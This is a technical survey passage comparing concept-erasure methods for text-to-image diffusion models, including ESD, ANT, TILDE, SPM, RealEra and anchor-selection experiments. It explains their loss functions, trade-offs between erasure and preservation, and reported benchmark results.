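The choice of which layers to train can help protect other concepts, as a preservation constraint would. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so its effect depends on the words in the prompt, and ESD-u trains the rest of the denoising network. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh with ESD-u, traces of his style also disappeared from the model's imitations of other artists' styles. They recommend ESD-x for named styles and ESD-u for nudity and objects.

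In a test of erasing five modern artists and art series, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely a picture was to be by the same artist as five real works. Genuine works averaged 3.85 and the original model's imitations 3.21. After erasure with ESD-x, the average was 1.12, compared with 2.00 for Safe Latent Diffusion. The style had clearly gone, although a picture unrelated to the prompt would also score close to 1.

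Whole classes of objects were harder to erase. Ten ESD-u models were trained, each with one class erased, and an image classifier was used to check 500 pictures of every class. On average, recognition of the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but recognition of the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing French horns cut their recognition from 99.6% to 0.4% and that of the other classes from 75.8% to 49.4%. The classifier still recognized churches 54.2% of the time after they were erased, often because the model had removed the crosses and left the building.

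Raising η erases more and damages more. With nudity as the erased concept, they measured how far accuracy fell on pictures of ordinary objects:

| η | Nudity removed | Drop in object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising the guidance strength from 1 to 3 doubles the damage but removes only five percentage points more nudity. *Obliviate* (2026) reports a similar trade-off using a negative-guidance target on image generators that build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. Stronger guidance generally erased more, but it sharply raised FID on one of the models, EMU3-Gen.

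### Holding the unconditional prediction fixed

*All but One* (Hong, Lee and Woo, 2024) examines how ESD affects other prompts. It reports that objects in the edited model's images could be broken or unrecognisable, especially with short prompts. The same problem appeared in SDD, a related method that trains the erased prompt toward the unconditional prediction itself (η = 0). After editing, the same prompt and random seed also gave a different layout, sometimes with different content. Every method compared, including Ablating Concepts, changed layouts to some degree.

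Their remedy protects the unconditional prediction, which also shifts during training on "nudity" because the same weights produce it. If the unconditional prediction drifts by 0.1 while the conditional prediction for a retained prompt stays the same, the guided noise changes by 0.1 × (1 − s), which is −0.65 at s = 7.5.

Zhang and colleagues summarise the remedy as a replacement for the usual constraint on retained concepts:

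‖ε_θ(z_t, ∅, t) − ε_θ′(z_t, ∅, t)‖² < δ

In practice, Hong and colleagues add the squared difference to the loss with a weight λ. The other part of their loss changes only what the prompt adds to the unconditional prediction, and a stopped gradient keeps it from directly changing the unconditional prediction itself. The squared-difference term needs no list of retained concepts, so nobody has to guess which ones matter. But it covers only the empty prompt and does not directly protect neighbouring concepts whose predictions change.

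The survey groups the method with ESD, but it isn't purely anchor-free. One version suppresses the network's attention to the erased word and lets the model fill the gap, but the results depended heavily on the settings, so most of the experiments use a replacement that the user names. The method keeps only the largest values of the replacement's signal to avoid importing everything associated with it. Someone replacing "bubble guns" with "guns", for example, wouldn't want scenes of war. According to the paper's limitations section, naming a replacement is "mostly necessary".

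To erase nudity, they trained the model for 200 steps, then compared 1,000 pictures it made of random objects with those the original model made from the same seeds. SSIM, the structural similarity index, is 1 when two images are identical. The nudity score comes from the NudeNet detector.

| Method | Nudity score | SSIM | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.69 | – | 13.59 |
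| ESD | 0.04 | 0.231 | 14.27 |
| SDD | 0.05 | 0.309 | 14.11 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.45 | 0.657 | 13.68 |
| All but One | 0.33 | 0.762 | 13.19 |

FID scores hardly differ between the methods, but SSIM scores differ widely. SSIM is a strict test because it penalises even a good picture if its layout has changed, which a user who never saw the original wouldn't notice. The methods rank in the opposite order on nudity removal. All but One preserves the most but leaves about half of the original nudity score, while ESD removes nearly all of it.

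A larger λ preserves more and erases less, until the penalty overwhelms the erasure. The method also failed on painting styles. It either removed most styles together or barely changed the target style, so holding the unconditional prediction steady evidently doesn't separate styles such as Monet's and Van Gogh's.

### Steering away only after the first steps

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Set You Straight*, trace ESD's broken images to the first denoising steps, which determine an image's layout. Pushing away from the concept during these steps can move the sample to a region with no natural images, so their method, ANT, leaves the early steps unchanged.

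The idea came from an experiment without any training. The sampler used ordinary guidance down to a step t′, then reversed the guidance direction to move away from the prompt. With a well-chosen t′, a doctor became a fashion model and a man became a woman, while the picture still looked natural. Reversing too early destroyed the structure, and reversing too late changed only small details.

ANT trains this behaviour into the weights. Steps count down from the noisiest, and the loss has four parts:

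- above t′, the prediction for the erased concept should match ε_θ′(z_t, ∅, t) + η · g
- at or below t′, it should match ε_θ′(z_t, ∅, t) − η · g
- above t′, the unconditional prediction should stay as it was
- at or below t′, it should also stay as it was

In the two-number example with η = 1, the early target is (0.9, 0.2), which is the network's original prediction for the concept. The late target is (−0.3, 0.6), the same as in ESD.

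ANT's erasing stage covers most of the process, although the paper calls it "mid-to-late". The settings for t′ are 40 for celebrities, 43 for nudity and 47 for art styles, apparently on a scale of 50 steps, so ANT would protect only the first ten, seven and three steps respectively. This fits Yi and colleagues' finding that a prompt has most of its influence early, since an edit that began halfway through would come too late to remove much.

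### The case against anchors, and the replies

Li and colleagues object to anchors because developers choose them by intuition. Their example is MACE, an earlier method that three of ANT's four authors also worked on. MACE trains a small module for each concept and then merges the modules into the model. With "forest" as the anchor for "cat", it worked for simple prompts but produced incoherent pictures for more complex scenes.

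Defenders of anchor methods can reply that "forest" is a poor choice, since a forest can't take a cat's place on a sofa. Kumari and colleagues advise using a similar or broader concept, which here could be "animal". Developers can also choose the anchor by rule instead of intuition. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) uses a language model to pick the immediate parent category, or a clearly different concept of the same kind where no parent is obvious, and *SELECT* (2025) constructs its anchors automatically. ANT also requires developers to choose t′, which differs between celebrities, nudity and styles.

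Li and colleagues object that ESD disrupts the early denoising steps. This objection applies less to an anchor method, whose target at every step is the original network's prediction for a real prompt, and they accept that its samples end up as pictures of the anchor. ANT still uses ESD's extrapolated target for most steps and relies on the first few steps to start the image well.

Wen, Zeng and Ding (2026), in *AutoAnchor*, extend this argument with a theorem that updates with no anchor, or a badly chosen one, point almost entirely away from the set of natural images. The theorem assumes that the direction of such an update is close to random. Most of the conclusion follows from that assumption, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction nearly always points off a surface of much lower dimension. But the difference between two predictions of a trained network may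 be far from random.

Their experiments are more persuasive. They built an anchor automatically by masking the concept's name in sentences, collecting likely replacements, discarding near-synonyms and averaging the rest. They then adjusted this average until the network's attention maps for it resembled those for the erased concept. Adding this anchor to ESD lowered the CLIP score for Van Gogh from 24.94 to 22.00 and raised the score for retained concepts from 31.28 to 33.28. Even the unadjusted average raised the retained score to 32.63 without changing the erasure. For nudity, the full anchor improved ESD's erasure but raised the retained score only from 34.22 to 34.83.

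*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) argues that both anchors and negatively guided targets can lie so far from the erased concept that reaching them requires large, damaging weight changes.

### ANT's results

On the I2P prompts, NudeNet detected 743 exposed body parts in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 123 after ESD-u and 23 after ANT. ANT's FID on COCO was 14.44, compared with 14.04 for the unedited model.

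Most of that gain seems to come from the choice of weights. ANT tests many prompts and seeds and trains only the weights whose gradients are large for all of them. Training the whole denoising network with the same loss gave a count of 295, more than twice ESD-u's, so the new loss alone does not beat ESD for nudity. Choosing the weights from a single prompt and seed gave 323.

The celebrity experiment gives better evidence for the loss. Li and colleagues erased 100 celebrities and checked 100 others with a face recogniser. For this experiment they trained a module for each erased celebrity and merged the modules with MACE's formula, which explicitly protects retained concepts.

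| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| ESD-u | 4.1% | 39.1% |
| Ablating Concepts | 89.1% | 91.0% |
| MACE | 4.3% | 84.6% |
| push away at all steps | 1.9% | 77.9% |
| push away at later steps only | 3.1% | 80.9% |
| the same, with early predictions preserved | 9.1% | 85.5% |
| full ANT | 4.3% | 88.1% |

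The last four rows all use MACE's merging formula. Pushing away at all steps is essentially ESD's objective, but it keeps 77.9% of the retained celebrities, compared with 39.1% for ESD-u. The two runs differ in more than the merging, but the protection in MACE's formula probably explains much of the gap. The fairest comparison is between ANT and MACE. They erase equally well, and ANT retains 3.5 points more.

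Restricting the push to later steps helps only a little alone. Li and colleagues suspect that the early predictions change anyway, because the network uses the same weights at every step. Explicitly preserving those predictions retains more celebrities but weakens the erasure. Adding the two unconditional terms then improves both retention and erasure.

With 100 art styles erased, ANT's advantage over MACE nearly disappears. Its CLIP score was lower than MACE's for erased styles (20.60 against 22.59), which is better, but also for retained styles (26.78 against 28.58), which is worse. The paper does not test ANT on adversarial prompts or on newer transformer-based models.

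### Stating the destination without an anchor

ESD's lack of a clear destination is not inherent in doing without an anchor. George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, write down the distribution of images they want for each prompt before they choose a training method:

new probability of x ∝ original probability of x · exp(−E(x))

E(x) is a penalty that grows with the CLIP similarity between the image and the erased concept and is zero below a threshold. Suppose a prompt produces Pikachu 60% of the time, ducks 30% and lions 10%, and the penalty multiplies Pikachu's share by 0.01. After rescaling, the shares are about 1.5%, 74% and 25%, so ducks remain three times as common as lions.

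ESD's starting formula has the same form, with E(x) equal to η · log P(c | x), but it has no threshold. So even among images that don't show the concept, it gives more weight to those that resemble it less. When George and colleagues used TILDE to erase Pikachu, accuracy on neighbouring concepts was 76% with the threshold and 8% without it.

The formula works less well for a prompt that almost always shows the concept. If 99% of the images for "Pikachu" show him, the same penalty still leaves him in about half. The other half show whatever the model used to draw in the remaining 1% of cases, whereas an anchor lets the developer choose what replaces him.

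### Where each approach works better

For broad concepts such as nudity, pushing the model away from the concept tends to work better than steering it toward an anchor. Hong and colleagues' results support this, and in Heng and Soh's own tests ESD-u removed more nudity than their method, Selective Amnesia. Li and colleagues counted 838 instances of nudity after Ablating Concepts, more than for the unedited model. Settings must explain some of this, since Novello and colleagues removed most nudity with the same loss and careful tuning. Pushing away can produce a strange picture, but a developer who wants to block nudity may not mind.

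The case for using an anchor is stronger when the concept is a named person or character. George and colleagues tested ESD-x and Ablating Concepts on the same concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a vision-language model as the judge. The people and characters they tested were Brad Pitt, Lionel Messi, Mickey Mouse and Pikachu.

| Erased concept | Method | Erasure success | Neighbouring concepts | Unrelated concepts |
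|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | ESD-x | 98% | 23% | 55% |
| Characters | Ablating Concepts | 97% | 59% | 87% |
| Characters | TILDE | 99% | 64% | 87% |
| Styles | ESD-x | 70% | 71% | 82% |
| Styles | Ablating Concepts | 86% | 72% | 87% |
| Styles | TILDE | 88% | 76% | 84% |
| Objects | ESD-x | 77% | 58% | 78% |
| Objects | Ablating Concepts | 61% | 91% | 90% |
| Objects | TILDE | 97% | 72% | 86% |

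ESD-x and Ablating Concepts removed the characters equally well, but Ablating Concepts preserved more than twice as many neighbouring concepts. Models trained with an anchor also generate images that contain a person more reliably, as in Heng and Soh's celebrity test.

Ablating Concepts erased styles more reliably than ESD-x in this comparison, but Wen and colleagues found the reverse for Van Gogh's style, with CLIP scores of 30.85 for Ablating Concepts and 24.94 for ESD.

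For objects, the choice of method depends on whether it is worse to fail to remove the target or to damage neighbouring concepts. ESD-x removed target objects more often than Ablating Concepts, which left nearly all the neighbours intact. TILDE removed far more than either but, like ESD-x, lost neighbours that Ablating Concepts kept.

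## SPM and RealEra: small trained modules and protection for chosen concepts

Most of the methods so far change the network's own weights, so a developer who has erased Snoopy from one model has to start again with the next. SPM (semi-permeable membrane), which Lyu and colleagues posted in December 2023 and presented at CVPR 2024, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to the denoising network for each erased concept. A separate loss protects concepts sampled from a wide pool. *RealEra* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2024) also trains an addition, but it extends the erasure to whatever lies close to the erased concept and protects what lies further away.

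### A one-dimensional adapter

Most layers of the denoising network multiply their input x by a weight matrix W. SPM adds a correction to the result:

y = Wx + (v_regᵀx) · v_sig

Training changes only the two vectors v_reg and v_sig. The product v_regᵀx is a number that measures how far the input x points along v_reg, and it scales the correction v_sig. Because v_sig starts at zero, the adapted network initially behaves exactly like the original. Lyu and colleagues attach such a pair to the linear and convolutional layers, which enlarges the model by about 0.05%. When they erased Mickey Mouse, adapters with two, four or eight dimensions did no better than adapters with one dimension.

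Freezing W does not by itself protect other concepts. The formula is the same as (W + v_sig·v_regᵀ)x, so an adapter acts like a restricted change to the weights and can harm any concept whose inputs overlap with v_reg. But because W is frozen, switching the adapter off restores the original network, so SPM can compare its predictions with the original's without holding a second copy in memory. Kumari and colleagues dropped their frozen copy because of the memory it used.

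Let θ′ be the frozen weights, M the adapters, c* a prompt with the erased concept and c the anchor's prompt. The erasing loss is

‖ε_θ′+M(z_t, c*, t) − ε_a‖²,  where ε_a = ε_θ′(z_t, c, t) − η · [ε_θ′(z_t, c*, t) − ε_θ′(z_t, c, t)]

When η = 0, the target is the anchor's latent noise, as in the general objective. A larger η moves the target past the anchor, further from the erased concept.

In nearly all their experiments, however, Lyu and colleagues use an empty prompt as the anchor and set η to 1, which gives the same target as Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). The published numbers for SPM therefore come from training with ESD's objective, but with different trainable weights and better safeguards. They provide little evidence about replacement by a named anchor. The only results for that are sample images, in which Wonder Woman becomes the actress Gal Gadot and the Joker becomes either Heath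 Ledger or Batman.

### Latent anchoring and the concepts it favours

The preservation constraint goes by the name of latent anchoring, where "anchoring" refers to retained concepts and not to the substitute. For a sampled retained concept c_r, it penalises any change in the latent noise:

L_anc = average over c_r of ‖ε_θ′+M(z_t, c_r, t) − ε_θ′(z_t, c_r, t)‖²

The total loss is the erasing loss plus λ · L_anc, with λ = 1,000 and four sampled concepts for every erasing example. The samples are text embeddings, so nobody has to write captions or generate images for replay, which Selective Amnesia requires.

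Protecting every possible concept equally would work against the erasure, since the pool would include the erased concept and its synonyms. Lyu and colleagues therefore draw each concept with a probability that falls with its similarity to the erased one:

P(c_r) ∝ (1 − |cos(c_r, c*)|)^α

They set α to 1. The erased concept has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself, so its weight is 0 and it is never drawn. A concept with a similarity of 0.2 has a weight of 0.8, and one with a similarity of 0.8 has a weight of 0.2. Training therefore protects the more distant concept four times as often. With α = 2, it would do so 16 times as often.

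The rule protects distant concepts more because Lyu and colleagues want synonyms to change along with the erased concept. But cosine similarity doesn't distinguish synonyms from related concepts that should be preserved. "Mickey Mouse" and "Minnie" are both close to "Mickey", so both get little protection. In one failure case in their appendix, pictures of Minnie deteriorate after Mickey is erased. Lyu and colleagues leave open whether erasing Mickey should also remove features such as his round black ears.

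*SPEED* also objects that adding random noise to embeddings, as it describes SPM's sampling, produces many meaningless points, and that protecting these uses up capacity without protecting anything a user might ask for. Its own ablation only partly supports this objection, because random perturbations helped, though less than ones chosen to stay closer in meaning. When Van Gogh was erased with a method that edits weights by formula, adding randomly perturbed concepts to the retained set lowered the average FID for four retained painters from 38.0 to 32.6, and the closer perturbations lowered it to 29.4.

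### Adjusting the strength to the prompt

The second safeguard operates during generation. Before drawing a picture, the system estimates how likely it is that the prompt refers to the erased concept, and it multiplies the adapter's correction by that estimate, γ:

γ = max(cosine similarity of prompt and concept, share of the concept's tokens found in the prompt)

The similarity comes from CLIP's text encoder and can be misleadingly low for long prompts. For example, it is only 0.46 between "Van Gogh" and a sentence about a swirling night sky "in the style of Van Gogh". But the sentence contains both parts of the name, so the token share is 1 and the adapter runs at full strength.

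Token matching has its own side effects. If the tokenizer splits the name into "van" and "gogh", a prompt for a delivery van will run the Van Gogh adapter at half strength or more. Latent anchoring may limit the harm. In sample images, concepts that share a word with the erased one mostly survived. In another failure case, the prompt contained "Mickey" but the original model generated something else, and the adapter still altered the image.

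### What SPM erases and preserves

Lyu and colleagues erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then erased Mickey and SpongeBob as well. They generated 800 images per concept from 80 prompt templates. In the table, FID for Pikachu, dogs and "legislator" compares each edited model's images with the original model's, while FID on COCO compares them with real photographs.

| Erased | Method | CLIP score, Snoopy | FID, Pikachu | FID, dog | FID, legislator | FID, COCO |
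|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | 74.4 | – | – | – | 13.24 |
| Snoopy | ESD | 44.5 | 72.2 | 45.9 | 55.2 | 13.68 |
| Snoopy | Ablating Concepts | 59.8 | 71.2 | 96.4 | 55.7 | 15.42 |
| Snoopy | SPM | 55.5 | 18.6 | 10.1 | 7.4 | 13.24 |
| all three | ESD | 46.9 | 137.2 | 50.8 | 74.0 | 13.46 |
| all three | Ablating Concepts | 60.9 | 102.8 | 67.4 | 55.7 | 15.50 |
| all three | SPM | 53.7 | 33.2 | 14.7 | 20.7 | 13.26 |

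SPM changes other concepts far less than competing methods, but the damage still accumulates as adapters are added. FID for "legislator" nearly triples between one adapter and three. SPM's erasure of Snoopy is also weaker than ESD's. When CLIP compares each picture with the name "Snoopy" and with the substitute, it matches 78% of ESD's pictures to the substitute but only 20% of SPM's. The substitute is an empty prompt, which is a poor match for any picture of a character, so the low figure doesn't prove that Snoopy is still there. Lyu and colleagues rely on sample images to argue that he is gone.

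The ablation removes each safeguard in turn while erasing Mickey, which shows how much the safeguards weaken erasure. Mickey's CLIP score in the original model is 71.9.

| Safeguards | CLIP score, Mickey | FID, Snoopy | FID, Pikachu | FID, legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 45.7 | 103.5 | 98.7 | 60.6 |
| latent anchoring | 53.7 | 50.3 | 42.7 | 27.3 |
| prompt-adjusted strength | 54.1 | 42.3 | 35.6 | 28.3 |
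| both | 63.0 | 31.3 | 25.6 | 10.7 |

Without either safeguard, the adapter does damage comparable to ESD's, even though the original weights are frozen. The two safeguards contribute about equally to reducing this damage, but together they also make the drop in Mickey's CLIP score about two thirds smaller. Lyu and colleagues say that Mickey has disappeared from the samples in every version, and that the lower scores reflect changes to backgrounds and other details. The ablation may also have used weaker settings than the main test. In the main test, Mickey's score fell to 52.0 when Snoopy's adapter was also installed, although Snoopy's adapter alone left it at 71.5.

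With both safeguards on, raising η from 1 to 10 lowered Snoopy's CLIP score from 55.5 to 50.6 and raised FID for Mickey only from 28.4 to 29.8. The same increase did far more damage in ESD itself, so the safeguards seem to prevent most of the harm that a high η would otherwise do.

The pattern holds for painting styles, where the recommended strength is double the usual value. Erasing Van Gogh lowered his CLIP score from 74.0 to 51.8 with SPM and 50.6 with ESD, while the FID for Picasso was 35.4 with SPM and 94.9 with ESD. SPM can also remove a single famous painting. After *The Starry Night* was erased, images of it scored 0.09 on SSCD, a copy-detection measure of similarity to the original model's version, while Van Gogh's *Café Terrace at Night* scored 0.87.

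Erasing nudity required five times as many training steps, η = 3, a weaker preservation loss and doubled strength. With these settings, SPM cut the number of exposed body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts by 85.3%, from 1,509.

### Combining adapters and moving them between models

Because each adapter only adds a term to a layer's output, several can run at once:

y = Wx + Σ_k γ_k · (v_reg,kᵀx) · v_sig,k

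Each adapter k has its own strength γ_k. A prompt that names Van Gogh activates the Van Gogh adapter fully and the nudity adapter only weakly. Lyu and colleagues stacked 20 adapters for Disney characters and report that pictures of other subjects stayed stable, whereas ESD's pictures converged on similar empty backgrounds. They give sample images for this test but no scores.

An adapter trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 also works without retraining in models that others have fine-tuned from the same family, because their layers have the same shapes and similar weights. Lyu and colleagues moved adapters to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and three popular community models (ChilloutMix, Realistic Vision and DreamShaper). An adapter for "cat" made cats vanish or turn into people, who often kept the cat ears. The nudity adapter transferred less well. For one prompt, it clothed the characters in a community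 model only after its strength was doubled by hand. SPM also works on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the larger SDXL, but these models need their own adapters because their layers differ in size.

Whether this saves time depends on the number of models. Training one SPM adapter takes 1.2 hours on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 0.4 hours for Ablating Concepts and 0.7 for ESD, so SPM is the slowest for a single model. The other two methods need a new training run for each model, so at three models Ablating Concepts takes as long as SPM. Each adapter also adds 0.15 seconds to an image that normally takes three seconds to generate, so 20 adapters double the generation time.

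Portability weakens security because a user who downloads the model and the adapter as separate files can leave the adapter out, just as with a filter. A developer could prevent this by permanently adding v_sig·v_regᵀ to W, but the adapter's strength would then no longer depend on the prompt. In the Mickey ablation, a fixed strength corresponds to the row with latent anchoring alone, where FID for Snoopy is 50.3 instead of 31.3.

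### Later tests of SPM

In March 2025, *SPEED* repeated the Snoopy test with the same templates. SPM's FID for Mickey was 31.2, close to the 28.4 that Lyu and colleagues had found. Ablating Concepts had an FID of 37.1, compared with 110.9 in the earlier comparison, so SPM's large advantage over it seems to depend on how each team ran Ablating Concepts. UCE, which computes new cross-attention weights by formula, did better than both, with an FID of 24.9 for Mickey and a slightly lower CLIP score for Snoopy.

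*Erasing with Precision* (February 2025) compared 11 methods on prompts that evoke an erased concept without naming it. A picture scores zero if two checks still find the concept. Otherwise, its score is its similarity to the original model's picture, so higher is better. SPM averaged 0.205 for artistic styles. Its average of 0.286 for objects was the second-lowest in that category. For celebrities it averaged 0.749, the highest of the 11, perhaps partly because edits that leave most of the picture unchanged score higher on this measure.

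After SPM had erased Van Gogh's style, the prompt "A painting of starry night" still produced it. SPM's prompt-adjusted strength probably contributes to such failures. Because the prompt contains neither "van" nor "gogh", only the cosine similarity can activate the adapter, and the adapter's correction is weakest for prompts that avoid the name.

The same evaluation casts doubt on the claim that SPM preserves everyday images almost perfectly. SPM scored about 0.81 for image fidelity on COCO captions, while nine of the other ten methods scored at least 0.94. A score of 0.81 means the distance from the reference images, measured with CLIP features instead of Inception features, grew by 19%. The tests used reimplementations of the methods, which may partly explain why this result conflicts with the unchanged FID that Lyu and colleagues report.

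### RealEra: erasing the surroundings too

Liu and colleagues address this weakness, which they call "concept residue". After the earlier method MACE had erased "airplane", a prompt for an Antonov An-225 taking off still produced an airplane. Similarly, a prompt for a still from *Mission: Impossible* can produce Tom Cruise even after that concept has been erased. To prevent this, they erase a region around the concept in the space of text embeddings.

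To find points in that region, RealEra takes the embedding e of the erased prompt, draws a random vector v and moves e some distance r toward it:

e′ = e + r · (v − e)/‖v − e‖

RealEra treats e′ as an "associated concept" if the distance r is below a limit D_1 and the cosine similarity between e and e′ falls within a set range. If r is between D_1 and a larger limit D_2, and the similarity is below that range, e′ becomes a retained concept.

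Suppose e is (1, 0) and v is (1, 1), so the movement is straight up. With r = 0.5, the new point is (1, 0.5) and its similarity to e is 0.89. With r = 2, the new point is (1, 2) and its similarity is 0.45. If D_1 were 1 and the lowest accepted similarity were 0.6, training would erase the first point and protect the second.

This procedure mines neighbours without looking up actual associations. It relies on the assumption that "An-225" lies near "airplane" in the embedding space and that random points in the area represent it well enough.

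Training has two stages, and the first one does change original weights. A formula finds new key and value matrices for the cross-attention layers by minimising

Σ ‖W·e_i − W_orig·e_i*‖² + 0.1 · Σ ‖W·e_j − W_orig·e_j‖²

The first sum is over the erased concept and its associated points e_i, each with an anchor embedding e_i*. The second is over the retained points e_j. Liu and colleagues found that mapping many points to one anchor was too strict and harmed image quality, so they also perturb the anchor's embedding slightly.

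The second stage freezes the result and trains a LoRA module, short for low-rank adaptation, which adds a product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. If B has one column and A one row, this is SPM's adapter at a fixed strength. The module aligns the latent noise. On odd-numbered steps, the loss is

‖ε_θ(z_t, c*, t) − ε_θ′(z_t, c, t)‖²

where θ stands for the edited network, θ′ for the original, c* for the erased prompt and c for the anchor's. The noisy latents z_t come from pictures of the anchor. The paper's algorithm listing swaps the symbols for the two networks, which makes it look as if the edited network supplied the anchor's prediction. But the text under the equations assigns them as shown here, and the reverse would train the anchor's prompt to produce the erased concept.

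On even-numbered steps, an associated point e′ replaces the erased prompt, and a second term protects a retained point e″:

‖ε_θ(z_t, e′, t) − ε_θ′(z_t, c, t)‖² + ‖ε_θ(z_t, e″, t) − ε_θ′(z_t, e″, t)‖²

### RealEra's results

The main test erased each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in turn. CLIP then classified pictures generated from the erased class's name, from its synonyms and from the names of the other nine classes. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the class in each of these three sets of pictures, averaged over the ten erasures.

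| Method | Erased class | Synonyms | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 98.6% | 83.6% | 98.6% |
| SPM | 76.6% | 79.9% | 98.6% |
| ESD-u | 18.3% | 16.3% | 86.8% |
| MACE | 8.5% | 10.5% | 97.4% |
| RealEra | 5.7% | 8.4% | 95.9% |

RealEra erases slightly more than MACE and preserves slightly less. SPM preserves everything else but leaves most of the objects it was meant to erase. After erasure, automobiles were still recognised 92.3% of the time and cats 22.3%. The settings used for SPM and Ablating Concepts may not have suited everyday objects. Ablating Concepts left the erased classes recognisable 98.3% of the time, about the same as an unedited model.

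The ablation, on automobiles, shows which parts of RealEra matter:

| Version | Automobiles | Synonyms | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| formula only | 3.4% | 22.7% | 98.9% |
| plus noise alignment | 3.4% | 22.2% | 98.9% |
| plus associated concepts | 1.9% | 3.2% | 88.2% |
| plus retained concepts | 1.9% | 4.8% | 97.5% |

The formula accounts for most of the erasure, and aligning the latent noise adds almost nothing. Including the associated points removes most of the remaining synonyms but lowers scores on other classes by more than ten percentage points. The retained points recover nearly all of that loss. Liu and colleagues also found that sampling more retained points protects other classes better but leaves more synonyms unerased.

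The celebrity test used one prompt per person, describing them without giving their name. Only one of the five prompts separates the methods well. It asked for a still of Katniss Everdeen from *The Hunger Games*, and produced a recognisable Jennifer Lawrence in 82% of the original model's pictures, 26% after MACE and 12% after RealEra. UCE reached 0%, but it kept only 77% of the other celebrities recognisable, compared with 92% for RealEra. The prompts for Mariah Carey and Leonardo DiCaprio are weak tests, because the original model drew a recognisable likeness only about 1% of the time. Across the five erasures, other celebrities remained recognisable in 91.3% of pictures with RealEra and 96.5% with MACE.

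On painting styles, RealEra usually lowered the erased artist's CLIP score more than MACE did, but MACE scored better on the paper's own combined measure for all five artists. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet found 93 exposed body parts after RealEra and 111 after MACE, compared with 743 for the original model. RealEra's total was lower mostly because it left fewer exposed bellies and male chests, while MACE left fewer exposed female breasts and genitals (18 against 27). ANT later reduced the total to 23.

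### Which concepts each method puts at risk

SPM's sampling rule and its prompt-adjusted strength both tend toward leaving a prompt alone, so the main risk is that the concept survives under another description, as with the starry night. This may be acceptable when removing one cartoon character and keeping everything else unchanged, but much less so for nudity, which many prompts evoke without naming.

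RealEra has the opposite risk, because it moves everything within the chosen distance toward the anchor, whether that is another name for the erased concept or an unrelated person with a similar embedding. This probably explains why it scores about five points lower than MACE on other celebrities. CIFAR-10 is a mild test of this risk, because although the other nine classes include trucks when automobiles are erased, they include no helicopters or gliders when airplanes are erased. RealEra also does not explicitly protect concepts beyond D_2.

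Both dangers are common in other methods. *EMMA*, a benchmark from December 2025, found that concepts similar to the erased one are the hardest to retain, and that MACE's erasure accuracy for objects fell from 98.6% when prompts named the object to 70.5% when they used long descriptions. Distance between embeddings is a crude guide to which similar concepts to erase and which to keep, and some later methods instead protect siblings of the erased concept, such as other breeds of dog.

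## How the choice of anchor changes the result: the AGE and SELECT experiments

SPM and RealEra select the concepts to protect with some care but, like most earlier methods, leave the choice of anchor to the developer. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) erased the same concepts with different anchors and measured the difference. Based on the results, they developed AGE (Adaptive Guided Erasure), which searches for an anchor during training. The October 2026 revision of *SELECT* makes a similar comparison on other concepts and picks its anchor before training starts.

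### NetFive, a yardstick for damage

Bui and colleagues built a test set, NetFive, from 25 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. NetFive has five groups (dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment), each with one main concept and four related concepts. In the dog group, the main concept is the English springer, and the related concepts are the Clumber spaniel, English setter, Blenheim spaniel and Border collie.

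The related concepts in NetFive were chosen by generating 500 images of each main concept and checking which other classes ResNet-50, an image classifier, often ranked in its top ten. Clumber spaniels appeared in the top ten for 315 of the 500 springer images, and Border collies for only 39. "Related" therefore means that the classifier tends to confuse the two concepts, mostly because they look alike.

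After each erasure, the edited model generates 500 images of every concept. A concept's score is the share of its images for which the classifier's top five guesses include the right class, and the damage is the drop from the original model's score. Bui and colleagues used the top five guesses instead of only the first because classifiers easily mistake one dog breed for another.

### Damage stays close to the erased concept

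In the first round, every erasure used an empty prompt as the anchor. Erasing the English springer brought its score to zero and clearly lowered the scores of the other dogs, while nearly all the non-dog concepts kept theirs. Bui and colleagues call this pattern locality, and it held for the other concepts in NetFive. Erasing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns or nudity also had little effect on the 25 NetFive concepts.

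Bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells) and oboes were the exceptions, because the model got worse at generating them whichever concept was erased. Even before erasure, it scored only about 60–80% on these two, compared with nearly 100% on most concepts. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two concepts affected this way were bell cotes and projectors.

Erasing one concept could also damage a second much more than erasing the second damaged the first. SPM's sampling rule and RealEra's distance limits cannot capture this asymmetry, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions.

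The scoring rule probably makes the damage look more local than it is. A concept that the model draws well can get noticeably worse and still be among the classifier's top five guesses, whereas one that barely makes the top five drops out after a small change. That would also explain the bell cotes and oboes. The pattern was less pronounced when Bui and colleagues counted only the top guess, and the classifier's confidence showed weak effects on distant concepts.

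In other experiments, erasure also damaged unrelated concepts. For instance, erasing French horns with Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) badly hurt the nine unrelated classes that Gandikota and colleagues tested. Damage from a single erasure is generally worst in concepts close to the erased one, but distant concepts can be damaged too.

### Seven anchors for the same concept

The second round erased each group's main concept seven times, with a different anchor each time: a synonym, two related concepts, a general term for the category, two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt.

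- Synonyms did the least damage but also erased the least. A garbage truck that turns into a "waste collection vehicle" is still a garbage truck.
- Unrelated anchors did about as much damage as the empty prompt.
- General terms erased slightly less well than most other anchors and still harmed the neighbours, for example when "dog" replaced the English springer.
- Closely related concepts that are not synonyms preserved the most while still erasing the concept. Examples are the Clumber spaniel for the English springer, and a moving van or school bus for the garbage truck.

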